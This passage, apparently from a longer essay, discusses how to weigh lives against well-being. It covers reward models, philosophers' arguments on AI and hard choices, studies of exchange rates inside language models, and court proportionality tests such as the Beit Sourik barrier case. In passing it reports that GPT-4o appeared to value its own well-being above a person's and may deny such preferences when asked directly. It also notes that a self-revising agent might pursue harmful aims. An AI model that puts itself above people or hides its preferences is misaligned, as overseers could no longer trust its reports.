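These methods remove the most disagreement when there are many options and people's rates fall within a moderate range. Better predictions can then improve every choice, and officials with quite different rates may agree on a programme like Mix A. Disputes about what to count are harder to remove, because they arise before anyone can draw a frontier. As *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* observes, the developers of an allocation algorithm have to define a good transplant candidate, and in doing so they take a side in the debate between usefulness and equality.

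If S and W are the only programmes available, the methods help much less, because neither programme dominates the other and the break-even rate of 250 is well inside the range from 150 to 400. Officials can still look for mixed programmes, since the frontier includes only programmes that someone has designed. But some decisions don't allow a compromise. When a government must either close a dangerous dam or keep it open, a model can estimate the loss of lives and well-being from each choice, but ministers have to decide which loss to accept.

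## Can an AI system learn the rate, or judge without one?

When S and W are the only programmes on offer, a trade-off curve leaves ministers to choose between them, but many AI systems would recommend one. Developers train these systems on large numbers of human choices, partly so that they can handle choices nobody has faced before. Such a system might learn an exchange rate from those choices, or it might reach a sensible judgement without one, as a good official does.

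### One number for every answer

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To improve its answers, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these preferences. This model gives each answer a number, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

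To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a common version of this assumption, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If *r*(x) is the number for option x, the share of people who choose x over y is then

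*e*<sup>*r*(x)</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*r*(x)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(y)</sup>).

For example, if 60 of 100 people choose S over W, the number for S must exceed the number for W by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41.

A reward model gives each option a single number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The model therefore assumes completeness. It cannot represent a pair of options where neither is better but they are not equally good.

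Suppose 100 people compare each pair of S, W and S+, the version of S that prevents 41 deaths. They split evenly between S and W. They also split evenly between S+ and W, because one more prevented death isn't enough to decide their choice. But 95 of them choose S+ over S. No three numbers fit these results, since the even splits require all three programmes to have the same number, while the preference for S+ over S requires different ones. The reward model's best fit is 0.66 for S+, 0 for W and −0.66 for S, which ranks W in the middle despite the even splits and predicts that 66 people choose S+ over W and 34 choose S over W.

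More data wouldn't improve the fit, because the model gives each programme only one number. But the poor fit doesn't prove that anyone finds S and W incomparable. We would see much the same results if half the people had definite rates below 244 WELLBYs per prevented death and the other half had definite rates above 250.

A reward model also learns people's sensitivity to wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines how people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system, including pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. In a pair about a nuclear reactor, "ignoring alarms" may have stood out more than "suppressing shutdown mechanisms". The paper concludes that people form their ratings on the spot, so different wording could change what the reward model learns.

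### Goodman and Chang on the limits of machines

Goodman, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that relying on single numbers permanently limits AI. Every machine learning application needs an objective function, which reduces good and bad results to one number that the program is built to raise or lower. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, no such number can represent how they compare, so AI can't resolve the choice between them.

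Goodman applies this to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn what people value from their choices. Goodman replies that people facing a hard choice may create new reasons by committing themselves to one option, as Chang describes. If an official commits herself to security and funds S, her choice does not reveal a rate she already had, so a machine that infers one from it is wrong about her.

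Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose a program estimates that each applicant has either a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of being good at a job, and the estimates are accurate for both men and women. If half of the men but only a fifth of the women get the higher estimate, the men who would be good at the job have an average estimate of 68 per cent, and the women who would be good at it have an average of 50. The program therefore favours suitable men over suitable women. Goodman cites a proof that, in general, a program cannot both make accurate estimates for each group and give suitable members of each group the same average estimate. He concludes that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par and that only a person can commit to one.

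The proof shows that the definitions conflict, but two aims can conflict even when one matters more than the other. Goodman's evidence for the further claim that the aims are on a par is that reasonable people keep disagreeing about fairness, but an epistemicist could accept that they do.

In his general argument, he also concludes too quickly that how a program learns limits what it can say. Developers could train a program on choices that people had labelled "first is better", "second is better", "equal" or "neither". Training would reduce a single number, the program's error, but the program could still learn to answer "neither" when asked about S and W.

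In a 2024 essay on AI, Chang argues that if machines are to make choices for us and share our values, they should face hard choices too. When they do, she writes, "a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

### Why Wang thinks optimisers miss hard choices

The philosopher Kangyu Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current AI systems can't deal with hard choices but thinks they argue for this badly. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and they are not equal. His definition covers parity but isn't limited to it.

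He starts with what he calls the Identification Problem, which concerns AI agents that make decisions by optimising. An agent that adds up weighted scores always rates one option higher or the two exactly equal, so it can't identify a choice as hard. The other standard method is to list the options on the Pareto frontier. S and W would both be on that list, but so would S and a version of W that helped only one person, and the choice between those two is easy. The list could also include two programmes that an official regarded as exactly equal. It therefore doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones or from ties.

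Measuring how undecided a program is doesn't help either. If it gives S and W a 50 per cent chance each, it might be treating them as equal or lack information. Wang thinks neither is the same as a hard choice.

He describes three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values:

- **Blockage.** Experts could agree on every relevant value and still agree that no single set of weights is correct. An agent that has to use one set would then be out of line with all of them, even though they have no disagreement or uncertainty for it to resolve.
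- **Untrustworthiness.** If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the war, we would think something was wrong with him. Wang expects people to feel a similar suspicion of a machine that never finds a choice hard.
- **Unreliability.** Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have talked himself into preferring it. A system that learns only from his choice can't tell which.

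The first of these is the most serious for a government. If any rate from 150 to 400 is permissible, an agent with a rate of 300 will recommend S over W as firmly as it recommends 41 prevented deaths over 40. The second is weaker, because people's suspicion might fade once they get used to such machines. Wang points out that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that never treat a choice as hard. He thinks the problem matters more for AI because people use it for a wider range of decisions and supervise it less closely.

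He also accepts that it can be useful for a machine not to detect hard choices. A self-driving car that left every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

### Several reward models that must agree

As a remedy, Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings in a person's mind to the members of a jury.

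Suppose an agent has four reward models, with rates of 150, 200, 300 and 400 WELLBYs per prevented death. They would choose as follows:

| Choice | At 150 | At 200 | At 300 | At 400 | Agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S or W | W | W | S | S | Hard choice |
| S+ or W | W | W | S+ | S+ | Hard choice |
| S+ or S | S+ | S+ | S+ | S+ | S+ is better |
| S with 60 deaths prevented, or W | W | S | S | S | Hard choice |
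| S with 80 deaths prevented, or W | S | S | S | S | S is better |

The agent now passes the small-improvement test, and a large enough improvement settles the choice. Ordinary ensembles, which combine several programs to improve predictions, usually take a vote, which here would have chosen S at 60 deaths and hidden the disagreement.

Wang presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it. The main difficulty is deciding where the four rates come from. If developers trained four reward models on different samples of the same data, the models might disagree only because the samples were small. The agent would then report a hard choice when it merely lacked information, which is the confusion Wang wants to avoid. He distinguishes his proposal from methods that guard against uncertainty about one correct set of weights, but the two differ in what the weights stand for, and the agent's calculations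 could be identical. People therefore have to decide which rates are permissible before the agent can identify hard choices.

A ministry that had agreed on a range from 150 to 400 could still let the agent settle thousands of small cases in which every rate in that range gave the same answer, and refer the rest to officials. But someone would have to choose between S and W.

### A machine that could change its mind

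Wang calls this second difficulty the Resolution Problem. Once an agent has identified a hard choice, it can hand the choice to a person or pick at random. Wang doesn't count picking at random as resolving the choice, because the agent still has no preference afterwards. People, by contrast, can often reconsider what matters to them and come to prefer one option, and they may become somewhat different people as a result.

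Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but under rules that people designed for their own purposes. A critic could reply that people also revise their aims using habits of mind that evolution and upbringing gave them. Wang accepts that people's surroundings shape them, but thinks they don't usually revise their aims under a designer's authority.

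Wang leaves open whether engineers should remove this limit. An agent that could change its own objectives might come to pursue aims that harm people, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Some trade-offs may also be for people to make, even if machines could make them. But some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them and are too important to make at random.

His standard seems too demanding for a budget, because ministers often settle hard choices by bargaining or voting, without any of them becoming a different person. It also seems too weak, because if an agent came to prefer security through its own deliberation, that would explain why it recommended S but wouldn't give the people who lose W a reason to accept the decision.

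Wang has four complaints about Goodman and Chang. They don't specify which kinds of AI they mean, and neither discusses language models, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. They don't explain why a machine has to recognise hard choices when older programs never did. They rely on Chang's theory of reasons, although machines don't respond to reasons, and they propose no remedy. Wang also thinks it is sometimes fine to pick at random, as with Lisbon and Barcelona, while Chang thinks random picking is always at least somewhat wrong when options are on a par.

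The first two complaints are fair. The third may support Chang's position, because if a machine can't respond to reasons, that is another reason to ask a person.

### Could designers commit in advance?

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), agree with Chang that people can usually compare unlike things, and expect a sophisticated robot could do the same. But they think parity creates a technical obstacle. S can be on a par with W, and W with S+, even though S+ is better than S. They infer that a program would have to learn from examples of pairs rather than from scores for each option. With 500 options, it could need 124,750 pairs.

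Wang's remedy suggests that the obstacle is smaller than they think. Four scores for each programme, or even two, produce this pattern without anyone having to label every pair.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that robots can't settle a hard choice by committing themselves, as Chang thinks people can, because robots have no authority to create reasons or duties, as a person does by making a promise. Designers can't easily do it for them either. If designers programme a robot always to choose S over W, it no longer recognises that choice as hard, and it will face a new hard choice when someone offers a slightly better W. Programming a full exchange rate would settle the new case, but also every later case before anyone had considered it.

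They end by suggesting that a robot might treat both options as good enough and flip a coin. That is sensible for choosing between two delivery routes, but for S and W it is open to Boot's objection that the people affected are owed more than an arbitrary pick.

McCay is more cautious about saying what machines will never do. In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, he argues that incommensurable values may slow the automation of work such as law, where people weigh justice against efficiency. He says an AI system that was brilliant at other tasks but bad at weighing such values would be only "super-ish". He proposes a kind of Turing test for these choices. In a 2026 post calling for *an incommensurability benchmark*, he accepts that systems might get better at them.

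Such a test would be hard to mark because a hard choice has no agreed answer. Examiners could check whether a system stays undecided when S improves slightly and decides when S improves greatly. But a language model trained on the philosophical literature might pass by repeating what that literature says about such examples.

### Exchange rates inside language models

Some researchers have investigated whether language models already have exchange rates. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated questions with the options in the opposite order, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

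They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

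To find exchange rates, the researchers varied the amount *N* of each good and fitted the curve

utility = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*.

Mazeika and colleagues treated two amounts as equivalent when their utilities were equal. On that basis, they estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

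Few people would want a government to use these rates. They also come from comparing lives with lives and one individual's well-being with another's, so they don't include a rate between deaths and WELLBYs. A rate estimated with the same method might vary with the amounts compared. Suppose the utility of preventing *N* deaths is ln(*N*) + 3, and the utility of *N* WELLBYs is 0.5 × ln(*N*) + 1. Preventing one death is then worth about 55 WELLBYs, but preventing 40 is worth about 87,000, or nearly 2,200 per death.

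The logarithm is also an odd way to value lives. Going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10, so each of the later 90 lives counts on average for a tenth as much as each of the earlier nine. If the curve fits GPT-4o's choices well, as the researchers report, those choices don't follow the rule used in British appraisals that every prevented death counts equally.

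### Do the rates survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased them and placed them within long software logs. In GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions of the questions correlated strongly.

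This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but exchange rates are more sensitive to small changes in utility. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. If *a* is 1 for two goods and a new wording raises the utility of one of them by 0.7, the exchange rate doubles. A shift of that size in a few outcomes would hardly affect a correlation across 500.

The rephrasing was also mild. It replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with questions such as "Which of these choices would you select?" and did not change how the outcomes were described. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) went further and described the same risks as either gains or losses. Three language models gave different advice in 34 per cent of comparisons between the two descriptions, compared with 7 per cent when they answered the same description again. In one version of the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed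 14 per cent of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 32 per cent and GPT-4o-mini changed 56.5 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two models that had seemed stable in the earlier checks.

The study tested advice about risk, so it doesn't show how much the ratio of 10 American lives to one Japanese life would change. But programme S also concerns risk, and an official can describe it as saving 40 people or as the only way to stop 40 people dying. If a system's recommendation depends on which description she uses, it isn't applying a rate to the facts.

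Other studies from 2026 had mixed results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models and four subjects, including religion and public policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from fitting, and at least 89 per cent for every combination of model and subject. The study then used these rankings in behavioural experiments and, as its title indicates, found a gap between the models' stated preferences and what influenced their behaviour. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether language models' average numerical judgements could all come from one stable utility measured in dollars, and its title states that the judgements are not self-consistent.

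Telling a model to play a particular person can also substantially change its stated preferences, according to earlier findings cited in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what models would pay from the options they choose. An official who told a model to answer as a police chief might get a different exchange rate from one who told it to answer as a psychiatrist. Such differences could be useful for exploring disagreement, but they make it harder to say which rate is the model's own.

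### Tests without the answer "neither"

Wang has a more basic objection to experiments that treat language models as decision-makers. These experiments assume that for any two options, the model either prefers one or is indifferent, so they cannot show whether it finds the options incomparable.

The objection applies clearly to *Utility Engineering*, where the model must answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent's preferences might have gaps. But they measure completeness partly by how confidently a model chooses, and a model can choose confidently only because it has learned to follow instructions.

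High predictive accuracy doesn't answer the objection either. Suppose a system picks at random when the break-even rate between two programmes is between 150 and 400, and has definite preferences otherwise. It is tested on pairs whose break-even rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so about 11 per cent of the pairs fall between 150 and 400. A researcher who fits a single rate will correctly predict about half of the choices in that range and nearly all the others, for an accuracy of about 95 per cent. The system would appear to have a complete ranking even though it has no preference between S and W.

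Wang goes further and says that behaviour alone can never separate a hard choice from a tie or from ignorance. He seems right about single choices, but he underrates what a series of questions could show. As in the survey test suggested earlier, researchers could allow the answer "neither is better" and then improve one option slightly. If the answer stayed the same, a tie would be unlikely. Ignorance would still be possible, but researchers could test for it by asking what further facts would settle the choice.

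### Judging without a formula

None of these arguments shows that a machine can't judge between S and W. People often judge well without a formula, and they learn to do so partly from examples, by seeing which reasons others found convincing and which decisions others later regretted. A language model learns from a vast record of such reasoning. If people can weigh deaths against life satisfaction without an exchange rate, we need a further argument to show that a system trained on their reasoning can't.

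A language model follows a formula in one sense, since it does arithmetic on billions of numbers. But that formula needn't contain a fixed rate between security and well-being, any more than an official's brain does. The lack of a formula for the right answer therefore doesn't show that a machine can't judge, because a formula that describes how the judge works is a different thing.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026) argues that a system can keep several values separate as long as it only describes the options, but that when it acts, it has to apply an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. This is true, but an official faces nearly the same three possibilities when she chooses between S and W. If her implicit weighting counts as judgement, we still need a reason to call the machine's weighting something else.

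Wang thinks a language model that recommends Lisbon isn't weighing the wine against the architecture, because it has no stake in either and is only playing the part of someone who does. That may be right, but officials also choose between programmes that won't affect them, and we assess their advice by its quality. Whether a system "really" weighs anything matters more for some purposes than others, so it helps to separate three things it might do.

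An AI system might predict human verdicts, as GPT-5.4 did in the study of life stories described earlier. It could also learn to predict which choices people find hard. Wang doubts that this is practical, because few people can tell incomparability from indifference and a panel of experts wouldn't represent the public. The series of questions described above would partly avoid this problem, since respondents need no special vocabulary to say that neither programme is better. But a forecast that 60 per cent of citizens would choose S is only a prediction of their opinion, and they might be wrong, or there might be no right answer.

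An AI system might also give good reasons, such as that W's beneficiaries suffer from severe depression, or that the people S protects have no other defence against attack. Readers can check such reasons no matter who wrote them, but they can't easily check whether the reasons led to the recommendation. Spizzirri distinguishes an explanation that is clear from one that faithfully represents how a system reached its answer. If a system recommends S when the description mentions lives saved and W when it mentions deaths, and defends each answer fluently, its reasons may still be worth reading, but its recommendation deserves little weight. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the same test should apply to officials' advice.

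Judging well doesn't give a system the authority to decide. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare that authority to chairing a meeting, which only the chair can do, even if someone else has better judgement. A system that predicted verdicts perfectly and argued better than any minister would still have no right to spend public money unless someone with authority had granted it.

An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows how easily people could treat a prediction of citizens' views as if it had the authority of a real vote. The researchers proposed replacing values like GPT-4o's with more acceptable ones by training models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. But they used language models to simulate the assembly. The models played citizens whose age, job, income and other details came from American census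 data, and the share of votes for each outcome became the training target. The researchers report that this reduced political bias. The simulation may also have been a fair guess at what a real assembly would say, but no citizen had deliberated or voted.

Suppose a ministry used such a simulated assembly to compare S and W and got a rate of 280 WELLBYs per prevented death. If ministers adopted that rate, their decision would require officials to use it, as officials already use the Treasury's £13,000 for a WELLBY. Ministers would still owe the people who lose W an explanation for choosing 280.

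## How do courts weigh security against harm to people's lives?

Judges often decide whether a government may harm some people to make others safer, and they have to explain their decisions in writing to the side that loses. Courts in Germany, Canada, Israel and many other countries make these decisions with a test called proportionality, which Prussian courts began to develop in the nineteenth century to restrain the police. Courts seldom choose between programmes like S and W, because most leave budgets to ministers.

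Suppose a government closes the main road through a market town to stop car bombs, and the traders go to court. The judge asks four questions:

1. Legitimate aim: does the closure serve a purpose that the law allows? Preventing bombings is such a purpose, but ruining a market because its traders support the opposition isn't.
2. Suitability: will closing the road help to prevent bombings?
3. Necessity: would some other measure protect people as well and do less harm?
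4. Balance: is the gain in safety worth the harm to the traders?

The closure is lawful only if it passes all four stages. The first requires a view about which purposes count, and the second requires a prediction. The third resembles the search for dominated programmes. If searching vehicles would stop as many bombs and cost the traders less, the closure fails whatever anyone thinks a life is worth. But if searches would cost the traders less and stop slightly fewer bombs, neither measure dominates the other. The judge then has to ask how much lost trade the extra safety justifies, which looks like a question about an exchange rate.

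The third stage avoids that question only if the judge reads "as well" strictly. A judge who says that stopping 19 bombs is as good as stopping 20 has done the balancing one stage early, by deciding that stopping the twentieth matters less than the traders' losses.

### A barrier through farmland

The Israeli Supreme Court applied the test in a well-known case, *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004). In 2002 the Israeli government decided to build a barrier to keep attackers from entering Israel from the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. By April 2004, the violence that began in September 2000 had killed 900 Israeli citizens and residents, and many Palestinians. Palestinian landowners and village councils north-west of Jerusalem challenged the orders to seize West Bank land for about 40 kilometres of the planned route.

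They first argued that the real aim was to annex land, since a barrier meant only for security would follow the border. The court agreed that the military commander could not build a barrier for political reasons, but it accepted his evidence that he had chosen the route for military reasons.

The villagers also had help from the Council for Peace and Security, a group of Israelis with security experience that included retired generals. Its members supported a barrier but wanted it further from the villages. They thought a route close to Palestinian houses would make patrols easier to attack, and that angry farmers queuing at gates would add to the danger. The commander wanted the barrier to include high ground and leave soldiers enough space to catch anyone who got through.

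The judges said they were not military experts and could not choose between these opinions on their merits. They gave special weight to the commander's opinion because he was responsible for security, and assumed that his route was the safer one. The route therefore passed the second and third stages, because it served its purpose and the council's less harmful route did not serve it equally well.

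At the last stage, the judges stopped deferring. They treated how badly a route harmed the villagers, and whether that harm was proportionate to the gain, as legal questions. The court's president, Aharon Barak, wrote of the route, "We are experts regarding its humanitarian aspects."

### Extra security and extra harm

The longest disputed stretch enclosed Jebel Muktam, a mountain that overlooks the road from Jerusalem to Modi'in. The commander called control of the mountain decisive. His route would have cut more than 13,000 farmers off from thousands of dunams of land (a dunam is a tenth of a hectare) and tens of thousands of trees. He planned only two gates for the whole stretch, both open only in the daytime, and farmers would have needed permits and faced long queues. The state had not offered them other land, although the judges had repeatedly suggested it.

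The two sides disagreed about how much damage there would be. In the village of Beit Anan, the petitioners expected the builders to uproot 18,000 trees, and the state expected 3,500. The judges didn't need to settle this, because they considered the damage great even by the state's figures.

The judges compared the commander's route with the alternatives rather than with having no barrier. The army could hold the mountain without putting a fence around it, and would still control the land on the far side. The judges concluded that the difference in security between the two routes was "minute" compared with the difference in harm to the farmers, and annulled the order. Around Beit Sourik itself, where the barrier would have enclosed the village on three sides, they told the commander to find another route even if it gave somewhat less security.

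The planned barrier would have affected 35,000 people and separated eight villages from more than 30 square kilometres of their land. The court let one order stand, for a stretch the parties hardly disputed, and annulled all or part of the other seven. According to *Beit Sourik Village Council et al. v. The Government of Israel* (2004), a summary by the Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked, the ruling voided the route along 30 of the 40 kilometres.

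Comparing two routes can be much easier than deciding whether a barrier is worth its cost at all. The judgment contains no estimate of the deaths that each route would prevent, but invented figures show the difference:

| Route | Deaths prevented per year | WELLBYs lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's | 50 | 10,000 |
| Alternative | 48 | 4,000 |

Compared with no barrier, the commander's route reduces well-being by 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 WELLBYs for each death it prevents. If reasonable rates run from 150 to 400, as in the earlier example, reasonable people can disagree about whether to build it. But compared with the alternative, the commander's route prevents two more deaths and reduces well-being by another 6,000 WELLBYs, or 3,000 per death. The alternative is better at every rate in the range. A judge could annul the commander's route knowing only that the right rate is below 3,000.

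This wouldn't work if the alternative prevented only 30 deaths. Preventing each of the extra 20 would then mean losing 300 WELLBYs, and the judge would need a much more precise estimate of the exchange rate.

The court didn't choose the new route. It said there is often a "zone of proportionality", within which the authorities may pick any of several lawful measures. This resembles a permissible range, since the judges reject options outside the zone without ranking those inside it. In an Oxford thesis on judicial reasoning, Grant (2014) argues that incommensurable values produce a range within which a judge may reasonably decide either way. Like Boot, he thinks that even a large improvement in one option may not make it the only correct choice. If he is right, courts will annul fewer decisions than people who believe in a single correct rate would expect.

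### Criticism from both sides

Efraim Halevy, who joined the case in support of the state, argued that moving the barrier closer to the houses and schools of the Israeli town of Mevasseret Zion would endanger its residents. Other residents of the town sided with the villagers and feared that the barrier would ruin good relations with their neighbours. If Halevy was right, the ruling made the town's residents more likely to be killed so that the villagers could reach their fields.

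A supporter of the commander could also object to the word "minute". The judges had said they could not assess military questions, and the commander had told them the mountain was decisive. To call the loss of security small, they had to make a military estimate of its size. They could reply that they meant small only in comparison with the harm to the farmers, but they would still need to estimate both to compare them. This is the weakest point in the judgment, and it is more noticeable because the judges deferred to the commander on everything else.

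Barak accepted that the ruling would not make the fight against terrorism easier in the short term, but he argued that obeying the law would strengthen the state in the end. His prediction may be right, but the court had no evidence about how large the benefit would be.

Critics on the other side objected to what the court had agreed to weigh. *Comments on the Israeli Supreme Court decision of June 30, 2004* (2004), by the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, welcomed the annulments and described the ruling as the first in Israel on the barrier's legal status. But nine days after the ruling, the International Court of Justice advised that building the barrier inside occupied territory was unlawful altogether. It was not convinced that Israel's security required the route, and it regarded the Israeli settlements in the West Bank as illegal.

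Someone who accepts that opinion will think that the safety of settlements should not have justified taking the villagers' land. No exchange rate can answer this objection, because it concerns whose safety may be counted. The Israeli Supreme Court returned to the issue in 2005 in *Mara'abe v. The Prime Minister of Israel*, a case about a barrier that surrounded the settlement of Alfei Menashe and several Palestinian villages. It attributed its disagreement with the court in The Hague mainly to different evidence, kept its own test, and ordered the state to reconsider the route.

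### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has tried to state exactly what judges do at the last stage. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he assigns three numbers to each side. For a right that a measure restricts and the aim that it serves, we can write his formula as

weight = (*I*<sub>1</sub> × *A*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*I*<sub>2</sub> × *A*<sub>2</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub>).

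*I*<sub>1</sub> is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*<sub>2</sub> is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. *A* is how important the right and the aim each are, regardless of the case. *R* is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy scores seriousness as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious, and we can use the same scale for importance. Reliability is 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. A result above 1 favours the right, and a result below 1 favours the aim. At exactly 1, the lawmakers may decide.

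In the dispute over Jebel Muktam, suppose that the farmers' losses are serious (4) and certain (1), and that their rights are of moderate general importance (2). The top line is then 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. Suppose also that protecting life has the highest general importance (4). The result depends on how a judge describes the security that the alternative route would give up:

| Loss of security | Evidence | Bottom line | Weight | Outcome |
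|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | Plausible (½) | 2 | 4 | The farmers win |
| Moderate (2) | Certain (1) | 8 | 1 | Either is allowed |
| Serious (4) | Certain (1) | 16 | 0.5 | The commander wins |

The Israeli judges would probably have chosen the first row, and the commander the last. The arithmetic doesn't help them agree, because they disagree about what to enter. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already complained that judges have no rational standard for weighing values, so they do it arbitrarily or follow custom without reflection.

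Alexy answers that some classifications are plainly correct. For example, a German court upheld a law that made tobacco companies print health warnings on their packets. The warnings interfere only lightly with the companies' business, while the dangers of smoking are serious. He also says that the formula, like logic, shows only what follows from its premises, and lawyers can argue about each premise.

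That is a fair description of what the formula can do, but judges still set the exchange rate when they choose the inputs. A judge who calls both the farmers' losses and a loss of security "serious" has already treated them as equally grave. The choice of numerical scale also affects the result. Suppose a serious interference with a value of light importance opposes a moderate interference with a value of moderate importance. On Alexy's scale, the two sides tie, at 4 × 1 and 2 × 2. If "serious" counted as 3 instead, the second side would win by 4 to 3, and we couldn't work out which scale is right from any facts about the farms or mountains.

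### A line and a rock

The best-known objection to balancing in American law is Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988). An Ohio law denied companies from other states the usual time limit on lawsuits against them unless they appointed an agent in Ohio and accepted the general authority of its courts. The Supreme Court weighed the burden on trade between states against Ohio's interests and struck the law down. Scalia agreed with the result, but wrote that comparing such interests was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". He would have struck the law down solely because it discriminated against companies from other states.

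Barak replies in *Proportionality* (2012) that judges compare how important it is to society to gain a little more of one value with how important it is to avoid a little more harm to the other, rather than comparing the values as a whole. Alexy replies that judges compare degrees of seriousness, and that a constitution provides the point of view from which they can call one loss more serious than another.

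Neither reply gives us a common unit. If we can't compare a line with a rock, we can't compare an extra inch of line with an extra ounce of rock. Knowing that the line is long for a line and the rock is light for a rock doesn't help either, unless length and weight matter for some common purpose. Alexy says that the constitution provides this purpose, but constitutions rarely state how much livelihood a small gain in security is worth.

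Scalia's comparison is flawed in a different way, because it involves two things that can never be compared. Even the longest line is not clearly "longer than the pebble is heavy", however light the pebble. But some choices between security and livelihoods are clear, as the argument from extreme cases showed. Hardly anyone would ruin 13,000 farmers to save soldiers a minute's walk. The values that courts balance may therefore lack only a common unit. Scalia's objection is too strong for lopsided cases like the invented figures for the two routes, but it still largely holds when both differences are large.

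### An order that someone lays down

A judge has to decide a close case even if reason can't settle it. Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, and the barrister Frederick Wilmot-Smith discussed this problem in *Justice for Foxes* (2022). In *Incomparable Values in Adjudication*, Emmanuel Voyiakis reads them as accepting that reason provides no answer when incomparable values conflict, but thinking that law can supply one. A legislature or higher court sets an artificial ranking, for instance that free expression comes before privacy, and lower courts must follow it. Only the legislature or higher court then has to choose without guidance.

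The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more optimistic than Sales and Wilmot-Smith that reason can rank values. On Voyiakis's reading, he thinks that different values can often be compared, and that people can discover some orderings by thinking, such as that rights override gains in welfare. If Parliament puts security before privacy, Waldron can therefore say that it got the order wrong, whereas Sales and Wilmot-Smith can say this only where reason could settle the order.

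*Fake Incommensurability* (Waldron, 1994) responds to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who had suggested that lawyers might choose a view about commensurability for its effects. For example, judges might do better to give free speech absolute priority over economic efficiency, even if the two are values of the same kind. Waldron agrees that the right procedure for an institution may not be the one that "a God or an archangel" would use. So someone who believes reason can discover how much security is worth may still want officials and judges to follow a cruder rule, because they will make fewer mistakes with it.

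Ranking values also leaves some conflicts undecided. Mather points out in *Law-making and Incommensurability* that a value can outrank each of two others without outranking both together. A rule that put security above property, and above freedom of movement, would not have decided Beit Sourik, where the villagers stood to lose both, along with much of their income.

Voyiakis objects to both accounts because they assume that judges must rank values. Suppose a man is leaving for his weekly card game when his ailing mother calls. Ranking family above leisure seems to require him to stay at home, but it is acceptable for him to go if there is only a slight risk that she will need him. The right choice depends on how urgent her need is, how much he would give up and whether someone else could help, and a ranking of the two values leaves out all of these factors.

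Voyiakis suggests that a judge ask whether each person's reason is strong enough to reject a principle that would permit the decision. He finds this approach in the UK Supreme Court's 2022 ruling on a new law restricting protests in zones around abortion clinics in Northern Ireland. The court noted that patients and staff could not avoid the protesters, that some patients were under great strain, that protesters could speak as forcefully elsewhere, and that the penalty was a small fine. On Voyiakis's account, the court found the protesters' objection to these particular restrictions too weak, without ranking privacy above free expression.

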